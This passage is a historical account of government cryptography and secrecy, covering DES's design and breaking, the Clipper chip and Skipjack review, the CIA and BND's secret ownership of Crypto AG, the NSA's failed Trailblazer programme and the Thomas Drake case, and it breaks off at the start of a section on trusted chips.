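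Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, set out the rules that made such paths improbable. For any input difference, no more than eight of the 32 pairs may give the same output difference, so each table the path passes through cuts the chance of success by a factor of at least four. Other rules force the path through many tables. The best remaining path passes through three neighbouring tables in every second round, with probabilities of 7/32, 4/32 and 5/32, which multiply to about 1 in 234. Biham and Shamir found a way to skip some of the rounds at either end, which leaves twelve, so the path must get through the three tables six times. The chance of this is about 1 in 1.6 × 10^14.

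Biham and Shamir's attack needs that same number of chosen messages, which is more than a million gigabytes of text. The victim's machine would have to encrypt all of it under the secret key. Trying every key takes more steps, but attackers can do it on their own computers.

Coppersmith wrote that after discussions with the NSA, the team kept its rules secret because publishing them would have revealed the method. He said the method worked against many ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. He acknowledged that, as one of the designers, he had strong opinions about DES. But his account is much easier to trust than the Senate's summary, because anyone can test the published tables against his rules. It also shows a weakness in Sloan's 1976 suggestion to generate the tables at random, since random tables would have resisted the method only by accident.

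The designers did not foresee every attack. Mitsuru Matsui, a Japanese researcher, later found a second method, linear cryptanalysis, which needed about 2^43 messages and did not require the attacker to choose them. IBM had a rule that covered part of this weakness, but Coppersmith recalled none that covered the rest and said a stronger rule would have helped. Even so, collecting that many messages from a victim was impractical, and he thought it much harder than trying every key.

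### Cheaper chips

In the summer of 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, used a $250,000 computer to break a DES message in 56 hours. Six months later the same machine and 100,000 networked computers together broke one in 22 hours.

That settled the question of key length, though not entirely in Hellman's favour. If a machine that could find a key in a day had cost $20 million in 1977, and prices had then fallen tenfold every five years, it would have cost about $1,300 by 1998. EFF paid nearly two hundred times as much for a slower machine. Tuchman and NBS probably had good reason to think the original estimate too low, but they gave too little weight to how long people would go on using DES.

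The committee's five to ten years ended by 1988. NBS had promised to review the standard every five years, but by then banks had bought a lot of DES equipment. In the foreword to EFF's book on its machine, Diffie (1998) predicted that even the most convincing proof of insecurity would not outweigh that investment. Landau still described DES as the de facto standard in 2000, while the government was choosing a replacement with keys of at least 128 bits.

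### The Clipper chip

The government's next proposal used a much longer key, but the government planned to keep a copy of it. On 16 April 1993 President Clinton announced a scheme to protect sensitive but unclassified communications while letting police listen with legal authority. Its best-known product was the Clipper chip, which AT&T was to build into a telephone security device. The chip used Skipjack, a cipher designed by the NSA and classified Secret.

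Every Clipper chip had its own permanent key. The government would split that key into two parts and give each to a different escrow agent, an organisation that held it in trust. At the start of a call, the chip encrypted the call's temporary key under its permanent key and added its identification number. It then encrypted this package under a key that the police held and sent it along with the conversation. An official who intercepted the call could open the package and read the chip's number. With legal authority, the official could then obtain the two parts of the permanent key, combine them, recover the temporary key and decrypt the call.

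Buyers could refuse the chip, and in August 1993 EFF published the administration's assurance that it would not propose new laws to limit the use of encryption. The scheme therefore depended on persuading people to trust a cipher they could not see. The President had promised that respected experts from outside the government would examine it and report in public. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly NBS, invited eleven experts, who would have to obtain security clearances and could not reveal the cipher's details, and six declined.

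### Five reviewers and five weeks

Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993), in *SKIPJACK Review*, described who the remaining five were and how they divided the work.

| Reviewer | Affiliation | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Ernest Brickell | Sandia National Laboratories | Specified a set of tests |
| Dorothy Denning | Georgetown University | Refined and ran tests at the NSA; looked for a differential attack |
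| Stephen Kent | BBN Communications | Compared Skipjack with NSA ciphers for classified data |
| David Maher | AT&T | Developed a way to assess the risks |
| Walter Tuchman | Amperif | Studied the chips' resistance to reverse engineering |

The reviewers were certainly qualified. Tuchman had led the design of DES, and Kent had spoken at the 1976 workshop. Their independence was less clear. Maher's employer was building the telephone device, and he kept working on it during the review. Another reviewer worked at Sandia, a government nuclear weapons laboratory. Kent already knew some of the NSA's classified ciphers, which made him useful but also meant that he had dealt with the agency before.

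The panel met from 21 to 23 June and from 19 to 21 July, and reported on 28 July. At the first meeting, Skipjack's designer explained the cipher and the reason for each feature. The head of the NSA's evaluation team described how dozens of the agency's analysts had tried to break it, many for at least a year. The reviewers found everyone forthcoming.

Skipjack encrypts 64 bits at a time, like DES, but uses 32 rounds and an 80-bit key. The reviewers estimated that a single Cray supercomputer processor would need more than 400 billion years to try every key, while a purpose-built machine with 1.2 billion one-dollar chips might need only one year. They also compared Skipjack with DES, whose key is 24 bits shorter. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try, so if the price of computing halves every 18 months, Skipjack will take 36 years to become as cheap to break as DES was in 1993. The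 reviewers concluded that this kind of attack posed no significant risk for 30 to 40 years.

The reviewers chose DES as their benchmark partly because nobody had demonstrated an ability to break it, and EFF broke it five years later. But the calculation still holds, because Skipjack's extra key bits multiply the work by about 17 million. A machine as fast as EFF's, which broke DES in 56 hours, would have needed roughly 100,000 years to break Skipjack.

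The reviewers also looked for shortcuts. Using suggestions from Hellman and programming help from NSA staff, they tested whether Skipjack's output looked random and whether it was correlated with the key or the message. They tried the all-zeros and all-ones keys, since DES has a few keys that weaken it. In DES, flipping every bit of both the key and the message flips every bit of the output, which halves an attacker's work. They confirmed that Skipjack did not behave this way. Denning found no differential attack faster than trying every key. The panel concluded that there was no significant risk of a shortcut.

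The reviewers said that five weeks was too short to establish that conclusion. A full evaluation would have taken many person-years, so they concentrated on how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. Statistical tests rule out clumsy mistakes, but a cipher can pass them and still be weak. In-house analysts are more likely to catch a designer's errors than to expose a weakness that their employer wants. NIST maintained that a trapdoor would be unnecessary because the police could already get the keys with a court order, but this was less reassuring to people worried about the NSA than to those worried about the police.

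Their third conclusion was that Skipjack's strength did not depend on secrecy, since they had assumed throughout that the attacker knew the cipher. The design was kept secret for two other reasons. If it became public, companies could build devices that worked with Clipper phones but did not give the police access, and foreign analysts could learn techniques that the NSA used to protect classified information.

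### Outside the conclusions

The reviewers knew that a strong cipher was only one part of the scheme. They also looked into how the government would protect the stored keys, how the police would handle them, and whether someone could take a chip apart. Because the key-holding system was still being designed, they left these findings for a later report. In 1994 an outside researcher found a flaw in another part of the scheme.

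It was also unclear whether buyers would receive chips that matched the design the panel had studied. The panel had run the design on a Cray but did not report comparing it with a finished chip, and the chips were built to resist attempts to look inside. British inspectors of Huawei's network equipment later faced a related difficulty. The panel's five cryptographers also had no special authority to answer the political question of whether the government should hold the keys to private telephones at all.

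The DES reviews also left gaps. The Senate staff were investigating allegations against the NSA. Participants in the 1976 workshop, however, had thought that lost or misused keys would probably cause more trouble than any attack on the cipher. One of them, Joseph Eachus, pointed out that an adversary would gain more for the same effort from bribery and theft than from mathematics.

Widening the scope of both reviews would not have been enough. The Senate committee considered the length of the key, and its estimate of five to ten years was reasonable, but DES lasted too long because nobody acted when that period ended. The Clipper panel was right about Skipjack, but the public had to wait for better evidence.

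### Skipjack in public

That evidence began to arrive in June 1998, when the government declassified the cipher. Within a year Biham and Shamir, now working with Alex Biryukov, had an attack that looked for differences that could never occur, rather than the likely differences their earlier method used. If a guessed key produces an impossible difference, the guess must be wrong, and the attacker can discard it.

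The attack worked on a version of Skipjack with 31 rounds, one fewer than the full cipher, and was slightly faster than trying every key. It did not overturn the panel's verdict, because it did not reach the full cipher and would have been impractical even against the shortened one. But one round is a thin margin for a design that dozens of analysts had supposedly spent years attacking. The NSA may have known the technique and chosen 32 rounds because that was enough, or it may have been lucky. Nobody outside the agency could tell which, because the government had declassified the cipher but not the reasons for its design.

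## Crypto AG: an encryption maker owned by intelligence services

From 1970, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned Crypto AG, a cipher machine company near Zug in Switzerland. The company sold many of its customers machines whose encryption its owners could break. Critics of DES and the Clipper chip knew that the NSA had helped to shape them, but governments that bought from Crypto AG had no warning that intelligence services were involved. More than 120 countries used its equipment at some point between the 1950s and the 2000s.

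Most of the public evidence comes from two internal histories, a 96-page account that CIA historians finished in 2004 and a set of recollections that German officials compiled in 2008. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) described both in the Washington Post, whose source allowed it to publish only excerpts. The histories reflect the views of people who ran the operation and were proud of it. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later obtained the CIA history and had no doubt that it was authentic, but found some details about Switzerland wrong.

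### From an understanding to a purchase

Boris Hagelin, the company's Russian-born Swedish founder, made his fortune in the Second World War from a hand-cranked cipher machine that the US Army ordered in huge numbers. In the early 1950s he developed a better machine that briefly stumped American codebreakers. They worried that any country with the money could soon buy a cipher they could not break.

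Hagelin was a close friend of William Friedman, the leading American codebreaker of his generation. Over dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington in 1951, they agreed that Hagelin would sell his most advanced models only to countries the United States approved. Other countries would get older, weaker models, and the Americans would pay Hagelin up to $700,000 in advance for lost sales. The National Security Archive (2020), a research group that publishes declassified documents, traced this "gentlemen's understanding" through Friedman's papers. American officials argued about the terms for years, but Hagelin kept his side of the agreement from the start. In 1960 the CIA paid him $855,000 to renew it, plus $70,000 a year and money for marketing to keep rival firms from winning contracts.

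Until then, the company had only withheld its best products. That changed when electronics began to replace gears and Hagelin needed outside help to keep up. The NSA designed all the inner workings of the H-460, an electronic machine that Crypto launched in 1967. Its output looked random but was much easier to break than a buyer would have expected. The company made secure versions for friendly governments and weakened ones for the rest. The NSA still had to intercept the messages, but it could sometimes decipher in seconds what might otherwise have taken months.

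By then Hagelin was nearly 80, and the CIA feared that he would die or sell the company. The French had already offered to buy it in partnership with the Germans. In 1969 the Germans proposed a joint purchase to the Americans, who accepted on condition that France was left out. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND agreed to buy the company for about $5.75 million, each paying half.

The Germans handled most of the concealment. A law firm in Liechtenstein set up a chain of shell companies and used bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate, so the registration papers did not name the owners. According to the BND's history, the law firm's annual fee was mainly for "silence and acceptance". Only one member of the new board, the manager Sture Nyberg, knew that the CIA was involved. The BND kept the accounts and delivered the CIA's share of the profits in cash in an underground car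 park.

### Running the company

Neither agency knew how to run an electronics manufacturer. The BND brought in Siemens, the German engineering group, to advise on business and technical problems in return for 5% of Crypto's sales. The Americans later brought in Motorola to fix unreliable products, and made clear to Motorola's chief executive that the work was for US intelligence. Siemens also provided cover, because Crypto's managers let their engineers believe that it had produced the designs arriving from outside.

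Sales rose from 15 million Swiss francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975, partly because the company spread rumours about its competitors and bribed officials. It once sent an executive to Saudi Arabia with ten Rolex watches in his luggage.

Ownership gave the agencies much more control than the NSA had over IBM or Engineering Research Associates. They could choose the managers, decide which countries to sell to and replace designs. The arrangement also no longer depended on one elderly man's goodwill. But the agencies now had to keep a business running, and by the mid-1990s Crypto was surviving on American subsidies. Because the company had to look like an ordinary Swiss manufacturer, they also had to deceive most of its employees.

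### What the staff noticed

Competent engineers kept finding the weaknesses. In 1977 the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages. Peter Frutiger, a Crypto engineer who had travelled to Damascus to deal with complaints, had apparently repaired the machines without permission. Heinz Wagner, the chief executive, fired him. The CIA was furious because it would rather have kept Frutiger on the payroll to keep him quiet.

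The next year Wagner hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer whom the NSA considered "too bright to remain unwitting". She and a colleague, Jürg Spörndli, tested one of the company's machines and concluded that they could break it with only 100 characters of matching plain and enciphered text. Caflisch later designed a cipher so strong that the NSA feared it would be unable to break it. Fifty machines containing it came off the production line before managers noticed. The company sold those fifty to banks and put the weak design back into the rest.

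Wagner eventually told some of the researchers that Crypto "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". They assumed he meant restrictions imposed by the German government.

In 1979 the owners recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, because they wanted someone the engineers would not challenge. He met NSA and German cipher experts every six weeks and brought their designs back to Zug. According to the BND's history, the weakness in these designs had to be undetectable by the usual statistical tests and, if someone did find it, had to be mistakable for human error.

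Widman also reassured customers. When Argentina suspected in 1982 that its Crypto machines had helped Britain in the Falklands War, he flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an outdated voice scrambler, and Argentina kept buying from Crypto.

### Bühler's arrest and the police inquiries

Iran had been suspicious since 1986, when President Reagan's remarks about a bombing in Berlin made it obvious that the Americans were reading messages from Libya, which also used Crypto machines. In 1992 the Iranians arrested Hans Bühler, one of the company's best salesmen, and held him for nine months. He knew nothing about the machines' weaknesses or the company's owners. Crypto paid $1 million for his release, with money the BND secretly supplied. The CIA refused to contribute, citing American policy on ransoms.

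Bühler came home in January 1993, lost his job that spring and began talking to journalists. The Germans had already been uneasy about selling weak machines to allies such as Italy and Spain, and now feared a scandal in Europe. In September 1993 they agreed to sell their half of Crypto AG to the CIA for $17 million. At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts amid the publicity that followed, but Iran resumed buying almost at once.

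The Swiss federal police had looked into the company before. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the six-member parliamentary delegation that oversees Swiss intelligence, reconstructs the first inquiry from police files. In 1977 Crypto's former head of research and development told the police that German and American intelligence owned the firm and had it build weaknesses into its machines. The report does not name him, but the date and the allegation fit Frutiger. Army signals specialists advised obtaining a suspect machine from abroad, which took until 1982. A year later they reported that they could neither prove nor rule out tampering, though the circuits did not match the user manual. They then concentrated on the security of Switzerland's own machines and had no resources left for the police's question.

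In 1994 the police tried again, questioning Bühler and 20 other current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two of them could describe any alleged tampering. The police traced the company's ownership to a Liechtenstein foundation with German capital, but no further. In their final report, in May 1995, they said they could not establish who owned the company.

The Swiss foreign intelligence service, then part of the army, had known since autumn 1993 who owned Crypto and that it exported machines with weak encryption. But the service told the police that it had no evidence of foreign intelligence agencies behind the company.

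### Disclosure

The CIA kept the company until 2018, when the remaining business was split in two. CyOne Security, formed by Crypto's managers, took over sales to the Swiss government. Crypto International, under the Swedish entrepreneur Andreas Linde, bought the brand and the foreign business. Linde said he had not known that the CIA owned the company.

The Washington Post published its account on 11 February 2020. It had worked with the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). In *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2020) pointed out that people in the field had long known about the rigged machines and that the classified documents were the new part. In 1995 the Baltimore Sun had reported NSA meetings with Crypto executives. But Crypto's managers could deny newspaper reports,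 as its chief executive had done on Swiss television the year before, more easily than they could deny the owners' own histories.

### What the Swiss delegation found

The delegation opened a formal inspection two days after the disclosure. Swiss law gives it the right to see secret papers and minutes of cabinet meetings, and officials may not withhold information from it. It interviewed 32 current and former officials, including three former ministers, and published its findings in November 2020.

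The delegation's most useful evidence came from eight boxes of operational files that intelligence officials had found in December 2019 in a converted military command facility. The foreign intelligence service had kept a private archive there, which the Federal Archives could not access. The delegation also read the CIA history, the surviving minutes of ministers' meetings with intelligence chiefs, and two notebooks in a former defence minister's handwriting that had ended up in a military library. It considered it lucky that the Crypto files survived, since the services had destroyed many other records over the years, some of them illegally.

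The files showed that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had collected customer lists and technical details so that it could read messages from the weak machines itself. After it became a civilian agency in 2001, it kept this access because the Americans agreed to share what it needed. The delegation regarded this as cooperation between the two countries' services, and therefore held that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what Crypto did.

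Inside the service, only the chief and one or two others knew at any time. The information spread upwards very slowly:

| Who | When they learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the foreign intelligence service | From autumn 1993 | The owners and the weak machines |
| First director of the Federal Intelligence Service, formed by a merger in 2010 | 2010 and 2017 | First the weak machines, then how Switzerland exploited them; he refused to accept a written note |
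| Defence minister Viola Amherd | August 2019 | Crypto's work with foreign services, and Switzerland's ability to use the weaknesses |
| Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet | November 2019 | A partial account |
| Parliamentary delegation | November 2019 | A partial account, presented as Cold War history |

According to GPDel, the intelligence services told none of Amherd's predecessors. According to the CIA history, however, a member of parliament on Crypto's board told Kaspar Villiger, the defence minister in 1994, who owned the company. Villiger thought he had probably discussed Crypto with the man but did not remember hearing that. GPDel could not establish whether he had been told, but it found a note from March 1994 in which the intelligence service withheld the owners' identity from him.

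The delegation had been asking about encryption for years. In 2007 officials gave it a fact sheet explaining that many manufacturers built in weaknesses at the request of the United States and its allies, and that Switzerland could benefit. It held another hearing in 2009. The delegation had the right to see everything, but that was little help while officials decided which facts to volunteer, and nobody mentioned that one of the manufacturers was Swiss.

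Even in 2019 officials were slow to share information. The intelligence service finished an internal assessment in September that contained everything needed to understand the affair. The delegation received it on 17 February 2020, a day before the defence minister did. The cabinet had asked Niklaus Oberholzer, a retired federal judge, to investigate. He started work with only an incomplete chronology and first learned what was in the CIA history from the press. The delegation took over his inquiry, gave him all its papers, and received a secret report of about 90 pages.

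### The export licences

The government's first public measures were against Crypto's successor companies. After a cabinet meeting in December 2019, the economics ministry suspended their general export licences, apparently to avoid bad press. The delegation found no legal or factual justification for the suspension. The companies could still apply to export individual shipments, and in March 2020 the government's export control group rightly concluded that there was no legal reason to refuse these applications.

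By then the ministry's export office had filed a criminal complaint, suspecting that Crypto had broken declaration rules by exporting weak encryption before 2018. Federal prosecutors had advised against it. On 19 June the cabinet authorised a prosecution and put off all decisions on the export applications until it was over. GPDel thought that this delay probably breached the state's duty of good faith, and that the complaint was an attempt to hand a political problem to the courts.

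It also considered export control law the wrong tool, because Crypto's machines were too weak, not too capable for the countries that bought them. The suspension mostly hurt Crypto International, whose chairman said he had also been deceived.

### Value and deception

The operation produced a great deal of intelligence. At times in the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA deciphered came from Crypto machines. American agencies could read 80 to 90% of Iran's intercepted traffic during its war with Iraq. Bobby Ray Inman, who directed the NSA during the 1979 hostage crisis in Tehran, told Miller that he had no qualms about the operation and had been able to answer about 85% of President Carter's questions about Iranian reactions. These figures come from the operation's beneficiaries, but the Swiss delegation, which had less reason to exaggerate the CIA's success,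 also knew of specific cases in which the deciphered messages had greatly helped Switzerland.

The owners saw the operation as legitimate espionage against foreign governments, but under Swiss law, a foreign service that uses a Swiss company to spy on other states may be committing a crime. GPDel concluded that the same activity is lawful if the Swiss service takes part to gather information about foreign countries. By that reasoning, the cooperation after 2001 was legal, but there is little legal justification for the previous three decades, when the owners had no such agreement with the Swiss.

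Customers, including some American allies, paid to protect their communications but had them exposed instead. Staff took risks they could not assess, and one of them, Bühler, spent nine months in prison. Spörndli had sometimes told himself that it might be better for the Americans to know what dictators were saying to one another, an argument he now calls "a cheap self-excuse".

Keeping the operation secret from Iran meant keeping it secret from most of Crypto's employees, but it is much harder to see why it meant not telling Swiss defence ministers. Israel, Sweden and Britain either knew about the operation or received intelligence from it. Telling one more minister would have added little risk, and Switzerland's reputation for neutrality was part of what made the company useful as a cover. The delegation wanted ministers to weigh the consequences for foreign policy, Swiss business and the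 company's employees before any future operation of this kind. It urged the cabinet to decide how much freedom the defence ministry should have, and when the cabinet itself must be told or give approval. The Swiss Federal Council replied formally in *Fall Crypto AG* (May 2021).

The delegation also wanted the government to buy encryption only from suppliers that develop and build it in Switzerland and are demonstrably Swiss-owned. Crypto had met the first condition, and the police had tried for more than a year to check the second, without success. Another Swiss company had sold insecure devices to the federal administration, including the intelligence services. The delegation's other advice was to keep enough codebreaking expertise in government to examine the machines, an approach that had worked better. Swiss specialists had found and fixed weaknesses in several types of equipment, and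 every check showed that the machines Crypto sold to the Swiss authorities were sound.

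## Trailblazer: a failed NSA computing programme and its inspectors

Swiss overseers learned the truth about Crypto AG decades late because officials had not told them. Some of their American counterparts knew by the summer of 2001 that Trailblazer, the NSA's main programme for sorting intercepted communications, was in trouble, but the agency kept it going until 2006.

### Too much to read

By the late 1990s the NSA was collecting far more digital traffic than its analysts could use. *System error*, a Baltimore Sun investigation (Gorman, 2006), reported an estimate that the agency threw away 95% of what it gathered without turning it into readable text or sound. The agency chose what to keep largely by where a message came from and whether it contained certain keywords. It then sent what it kept to separate divisions, so a message filed under Latin America might never reach an analyst tracking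 terrorists who raised money from drug smuggling there.

Trailblazer's planners wanted to convert everything into text or voice, look for patterns and for connections between people, and store the results in one searchable database. The system would forward important messages to the right analysts, who could then run their own searches. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director from 1999 to 2005, made the programme a centrepiece of his plan to modernise the agency. He signed its charter in March 2000, and the agency expected a first working version, built mostly from commercial technology, in fiscal year 2009.

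In September 2002 the NSA hired a team led by Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a San Diego contractor, to build a "technology demonstration platform". Washington Technology's *SAIC nabs Trailblazer demo* (2002) estimated the contract at $280 million over 26 months. At the time, an NSA spokesperson called the platform "a risk-reduction activity", according to Washington Technology's *Trailblazer loses its way* (2005). William Black, the deputy director in charge of Trailblazer, had worked for SAIC before Hayden brought him back to the NSA in 2000. Like the naval officers' move to Engineering Research Associates, this connection invites suspicion but does not show that the award was improper.

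### ThinThread

The NSA was already developing a smaller system, ThinThread. Ed Loomis, a software engineer, and William Binney, a mathematician, had designed it in-house to separate important communications from the rest. They said it also encrypted details that identified Americans, so analysts could follow a pattern of contacts without knowing who was involved and would need legal authority to find out.

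EFF quotes a Baltimore Sun report from May 2006 in which intelligence officials said that ThinThread had worked. They blamed its demise on bureaucratic infighting and on the White House's sudden expansion of surveillance after the 11 September 2001 attacks. The NSA kept one component and used it for warrantless surveillance.

Trailblazer's defenders had serious arguments for it. Hayden said that nobody else in American society handled as much data as the NSA, and that leading computing executives had whistled when he described the volume. In his 2016 memoir, *Playing to the Edge*, he wrote that his best technical people found parts of ThinThread elegant but thought it would not scale. The NSA also argued that Trailblazer was meant to change the agency's processes and culture, which would make a simple cost comparison with ThinThread unfair.

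ThinThread's privacy protection was legally doubtful too. According to a 2009 draft report by the NSA's inspector general, leaked in 2013, the agency proposed in 1999 to trace contacts through American phone numbers while hiding the numbers from analysts. The Justice Department replied that this still counted as electronic surveillance and was not permissible. The draft does not name ThinThread, but the method it describes is much the same. ThinThread's encryption would have protected Americans better than the warrantless programme did, but it probably would not have satisfied the government's lawyers in 1999.

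The best evidence on whether ThinThread was ready comes from a test that NSA evaluators ran in March 2002, parts of which are reproduced in the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004). The evaluators reported no technical obstacles to ThinThread and said that work with the pilot site was going smoothly. But users had no manual, one person handled their change requests, and the team had no agreed measure of success. The evaluators considered the limited documentation and staffing a serious risk to deployment. A modest budget could probably have fixed most of these problems, but nobody had yet shown that ThinThread would work across the whole agency.

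### From complaint to cancellation

The first warning came in July 2001, when outside reviewers for a study ordered by the House intelligence committee described Trailblazer as poorly executed and overly expensive. They returned in December and noted some promising changes, but censors have blacked out their other findings. The NSA awarded SAIC its contract nine months later.

That same month Binney, Loomis and their colleague Kirk Wiebe, all recently retired from the NSA, complained to the Pentagon's inspector general. Diane Roark, the House committee aide responsible for overseeing the agency, joined them. They alleged that the NSA had wasted money on Trailblazer, disregarded solutions to urgent needs, and altered or suppressed studies.

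While the Pentagon's auditors were at work, the NSA's inspector general issued a report on the programme's first three years. Gorman found from a declassified version that the inspector general's team could not identify Trailblazer's specific priorities or trace all the spending. The contracts set no limit on labour costs, and the NSA had overpaid some contract workers. Congressional staff persuaded their bosses to act in July 2003, and Congress took away the NSA's authority to approve major purchases without the Pentagon's permission. The Government Accountability Office never examined Trailblazer, because nobody in Congress asked it to.

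The Pentagon's auditors finished their audit in December 2004. The NSA rejected two of their six recommendations and accepted the other four only in part. It replied that the world's most advanced codebreaking experts were confident in its actions, and that the auditors had documented no evidence of fraud or waste. The auditors responded that they had only quoted the word "wasted" from the complainants.

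Hayden discussed the overruns in public in April 2005, at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing on his nomination as deputy director of national intelligence. When Senator Ron Wyden asked how large they were, Hayden offered to send exact figures later, but said that the NSA had underestimated the cost by "a couple to several hundred million" dollars and that the delays were worse. He attributed 60% of the difficulty to the problem itself. He also admitted that the agency had handed too much of the work to industry. It had written down its requirements and waited for companies to deliver, but they were no better than the NSA at inventing what it needed.

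At the same hearing, Hayden said he had tried to be completely open with the committee. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) later contrasted this statement with the warrantless surveillance programme, which the government was keeping secret from most of the committee's members at the time of the hearing.

Hayden's successor, Keith Alexander, at first planned to rework Trailblazer. In January 2006 Gorman reported that it had cost an estimated $1.2 billion and had produced only a few isolated tools and schematic drawings that nearly filled a wall. The NSA cancelled it that year. Type Investigations (2013) called it one of the worst failures in the history of American intelligence and noted that its total cost was still secret. The agency built the next system, Turbulence, in small, cheap pieces, but by 2007 Congress was complaining about it too.

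### What the released audit shows

The public first saw the Pentagon audit in 2011, with about 90% of it blacked out. The readable text includes the allegations and the NSA's general objections, and shows that Trailblazer was falling behind schedule. A decision on moving to the next stage was due in December 2004. The NSA postponed it to February 2005 because of technical problems with the demonstration platform, and then to late summer. The auditors also wrote that many people they interviewed had asked for anonymity "for fear of management reprisal".

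The censors removed the cost figures, most of the recommendations, and nearly all of the comparison between Trailblazer and ThinThread. Someone briefed on the full audit told Gorman that the auditors considered ThinThread more promising and quicker to deploy, and thought Trailblazer unlikely to deliver what the NSA had promised. This account would explain the agency's strong objections, but the released pages do not confirm it.

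Some of the redacted text was never classified. When the Department of Defense Inspector General released the audit again in 2016, the accompanying letter cited exemptions for national security, internal deliberations and information protected by statute. The statute cited most often in the margins is the National Security Agency Act of 1959, which lets the agency withhold facts about its organisation and activities. Censors applied it to many paragraphs marked unclassified. The executive order's ban on classifying information to hide inefficiency does not apply to information withheld under that Act.

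### The prosecution of Thomas Drake

Thomas Drake, a senior NSA executive, had helped the Pentagon's auditors and spoken to congressional investigators. In November 2005 he contacted Gorman. He has always said that he gave her only unclassified information.

The following month the New York Times revealed the warrantless surveillance programme, and the FBI began looking for the newspaper's sources. In July 2007 agents searched the homes of the four people who had signed the complaint, and in November they searched Drake's. Prosecutors never charged the four, but in April 2010 a grand jury indicted Drake on ten counts that carried up to 35 years in prison. Five were Espionage Act charges of keeping secret documents at home, not of passing them to anyone. The others were charges of obstruction and making false statements.

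The five documents were poor evidence. The NSA had marked one of them unclassified, and it declassified another after the indictment. J. William Leonard, a former head of the Information Security Oversight Office, was ready to testify that the second document should never have been classified. Drake's lawyers said he had kept some of the papers because of his work with the auditors.

In June 2011, days before the trial, the judge ruled that prosecutors could not black out as much of their evidence as they wanted. They withdrew exhibits rather than reveal NSA technology in court, and soon dropped all ten counts. Drake pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour of exceeding his authorised use of a government computer and received a year's probation and 240 hours of community service. The judge called the long delay between the search and the indictment "unconscionable".

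John Crane, a former senior official in the Pentagon inspector general's office, has since alleged that people there helped investigators identify Drake. If he is right, the auditors' witnesses had good reason to ask for anonymity.

### Protection for whistleblowers

When the four complained in 2002, federal law gave intelligence employees a way to report wrongdoing but little protection if they used it. The main whistleblower statute excluded the NSA. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 set out how staff could take an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general, but it did not ban reprisals.

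President Obama banned reprisals against intelligence whistleblowers in October 2012 in Presidential Policy Directive 19. The ban covers dismissal, demotion and the loss of a security clearance, which usually ends an intelligence career. Employees who lose a case inside their agency can ask a panel of inspectors general to review it. Congress wrote the main protections into law in 2014, extended them to contractors' staff in 2018, and later put the review panels into law.

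These rules protect people who tell an inspector general, a supervisor or an intelligence committee. They do not cover intelligence employees who go to the press, even with unclassified information, and the Espionage Act has no public-interest defence. Employees who suffer reprisal generally cannot sue, and the review panel can only recommend a remedy to the agency's head. Today Drake would have a formal right to help the auditors without losing his job, but still no protection for contacting Gorman. The rules would also have done little for the four complainants, who had all left their government jobs before the FBI searched their homes.

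### How much secrecy mattered

Trailblazer's worst problems were ordinary. Its first plan listed more than 1,000 priority items, and officials never settled on a common data format, without which the system could not sort what it collected. Managers attached their own projects to the programme to protect those projects from budget cuts. Government Executive's *The Success of Failure* (2007) describes six years in which the NSA passed the programme from team to team, each making it more complicated. Half a century earlier, the agency had likewise ordered Nomad built before settling its design. Unclassified projects fail in similar ways. In 2005 the FBI abandoned Virtual Case File, a records system that SAIC had also built, after spending about $170 million.

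There is better evidence that secrecy prolonged the failure. The Justice Department's inspector general criticised Virtual Case File publicly in February 2005, and the FBI abandoned it within months, whereas Trailblazer lasted about five years after its first bad review. Congress published more than ten unclassified reports that mentioned deficiencies in the NSA's modernisation, but few of them identified Trailblazer's problems, so outside engineers and taxpayers had few specific problems to object to. Bob Graham, who led the Senate committee at the time of the 2001 attacks, told Gorman that most members lacked the expertise to understand the NSA. Much of the oversight work fell to a few congressional aides.

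But secrecy cannot explain why the people with access to information about Trailblazer failed to end it. The House committee had a damning study in 2001, and two inspectors general had reported by the end of 2004. Congress withheld some money and took away the agency's purchasing authority, but let the programme continue. After September 2001, members feared that voters would blame them for the next attack if they cut anything related to terrorism. Publicity might have made them fear blame for the waste as well. The NSA cancelled Trailblazer within a year of Gorman's article, though Alexander was already reviewing the programme when the article appeared.

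## Getting trusted chips for classified systems

While Trailblazer was falling behind in 2004, the NSA was helping the Pentagon secure the chips inside secret equipment. In the 1950s codebreakers were important customers for the computer industry. Half a century later, chip factories cost billions of dollars and mostly served makers of consumer electronics. A Pentagon official told Congress in October 2015 that the department bought less than 1% of the world's chips (House Armed Services Committee, *Assessing DOD's Assured Access to Microelectronics in Support of U.S. National Security*, hearing transcript, 2015).

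The armed forces worry that someone will alter a chip so that it fails or leaks information, or will steal a secret design from the files sent to the factory. They also worry that the supplier will stop making the chip, because a missile can stay in service for decades while a phone maker moves to new parts every year or two.

At the hearing, Representative Jackie Speier imagined a naval blockade in which a ship's screens go dark because a foreign factory had put a kill switch, a hidden circuit that disables equipment, into the ship's radar. She said such a circuit might take as few as 1,000 transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. Brett Hamilton, a Navy engineer who examined suspect chips, replied that the largest commercial chip then had 20 billion transistors, so an inspector would be looking for one transistor in every 20 million. He added that a saboteur would need to know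 a lot about the design to build a kill switch, but one bad transistor might be enough to make a chip fail.

### IBM's trusted factory

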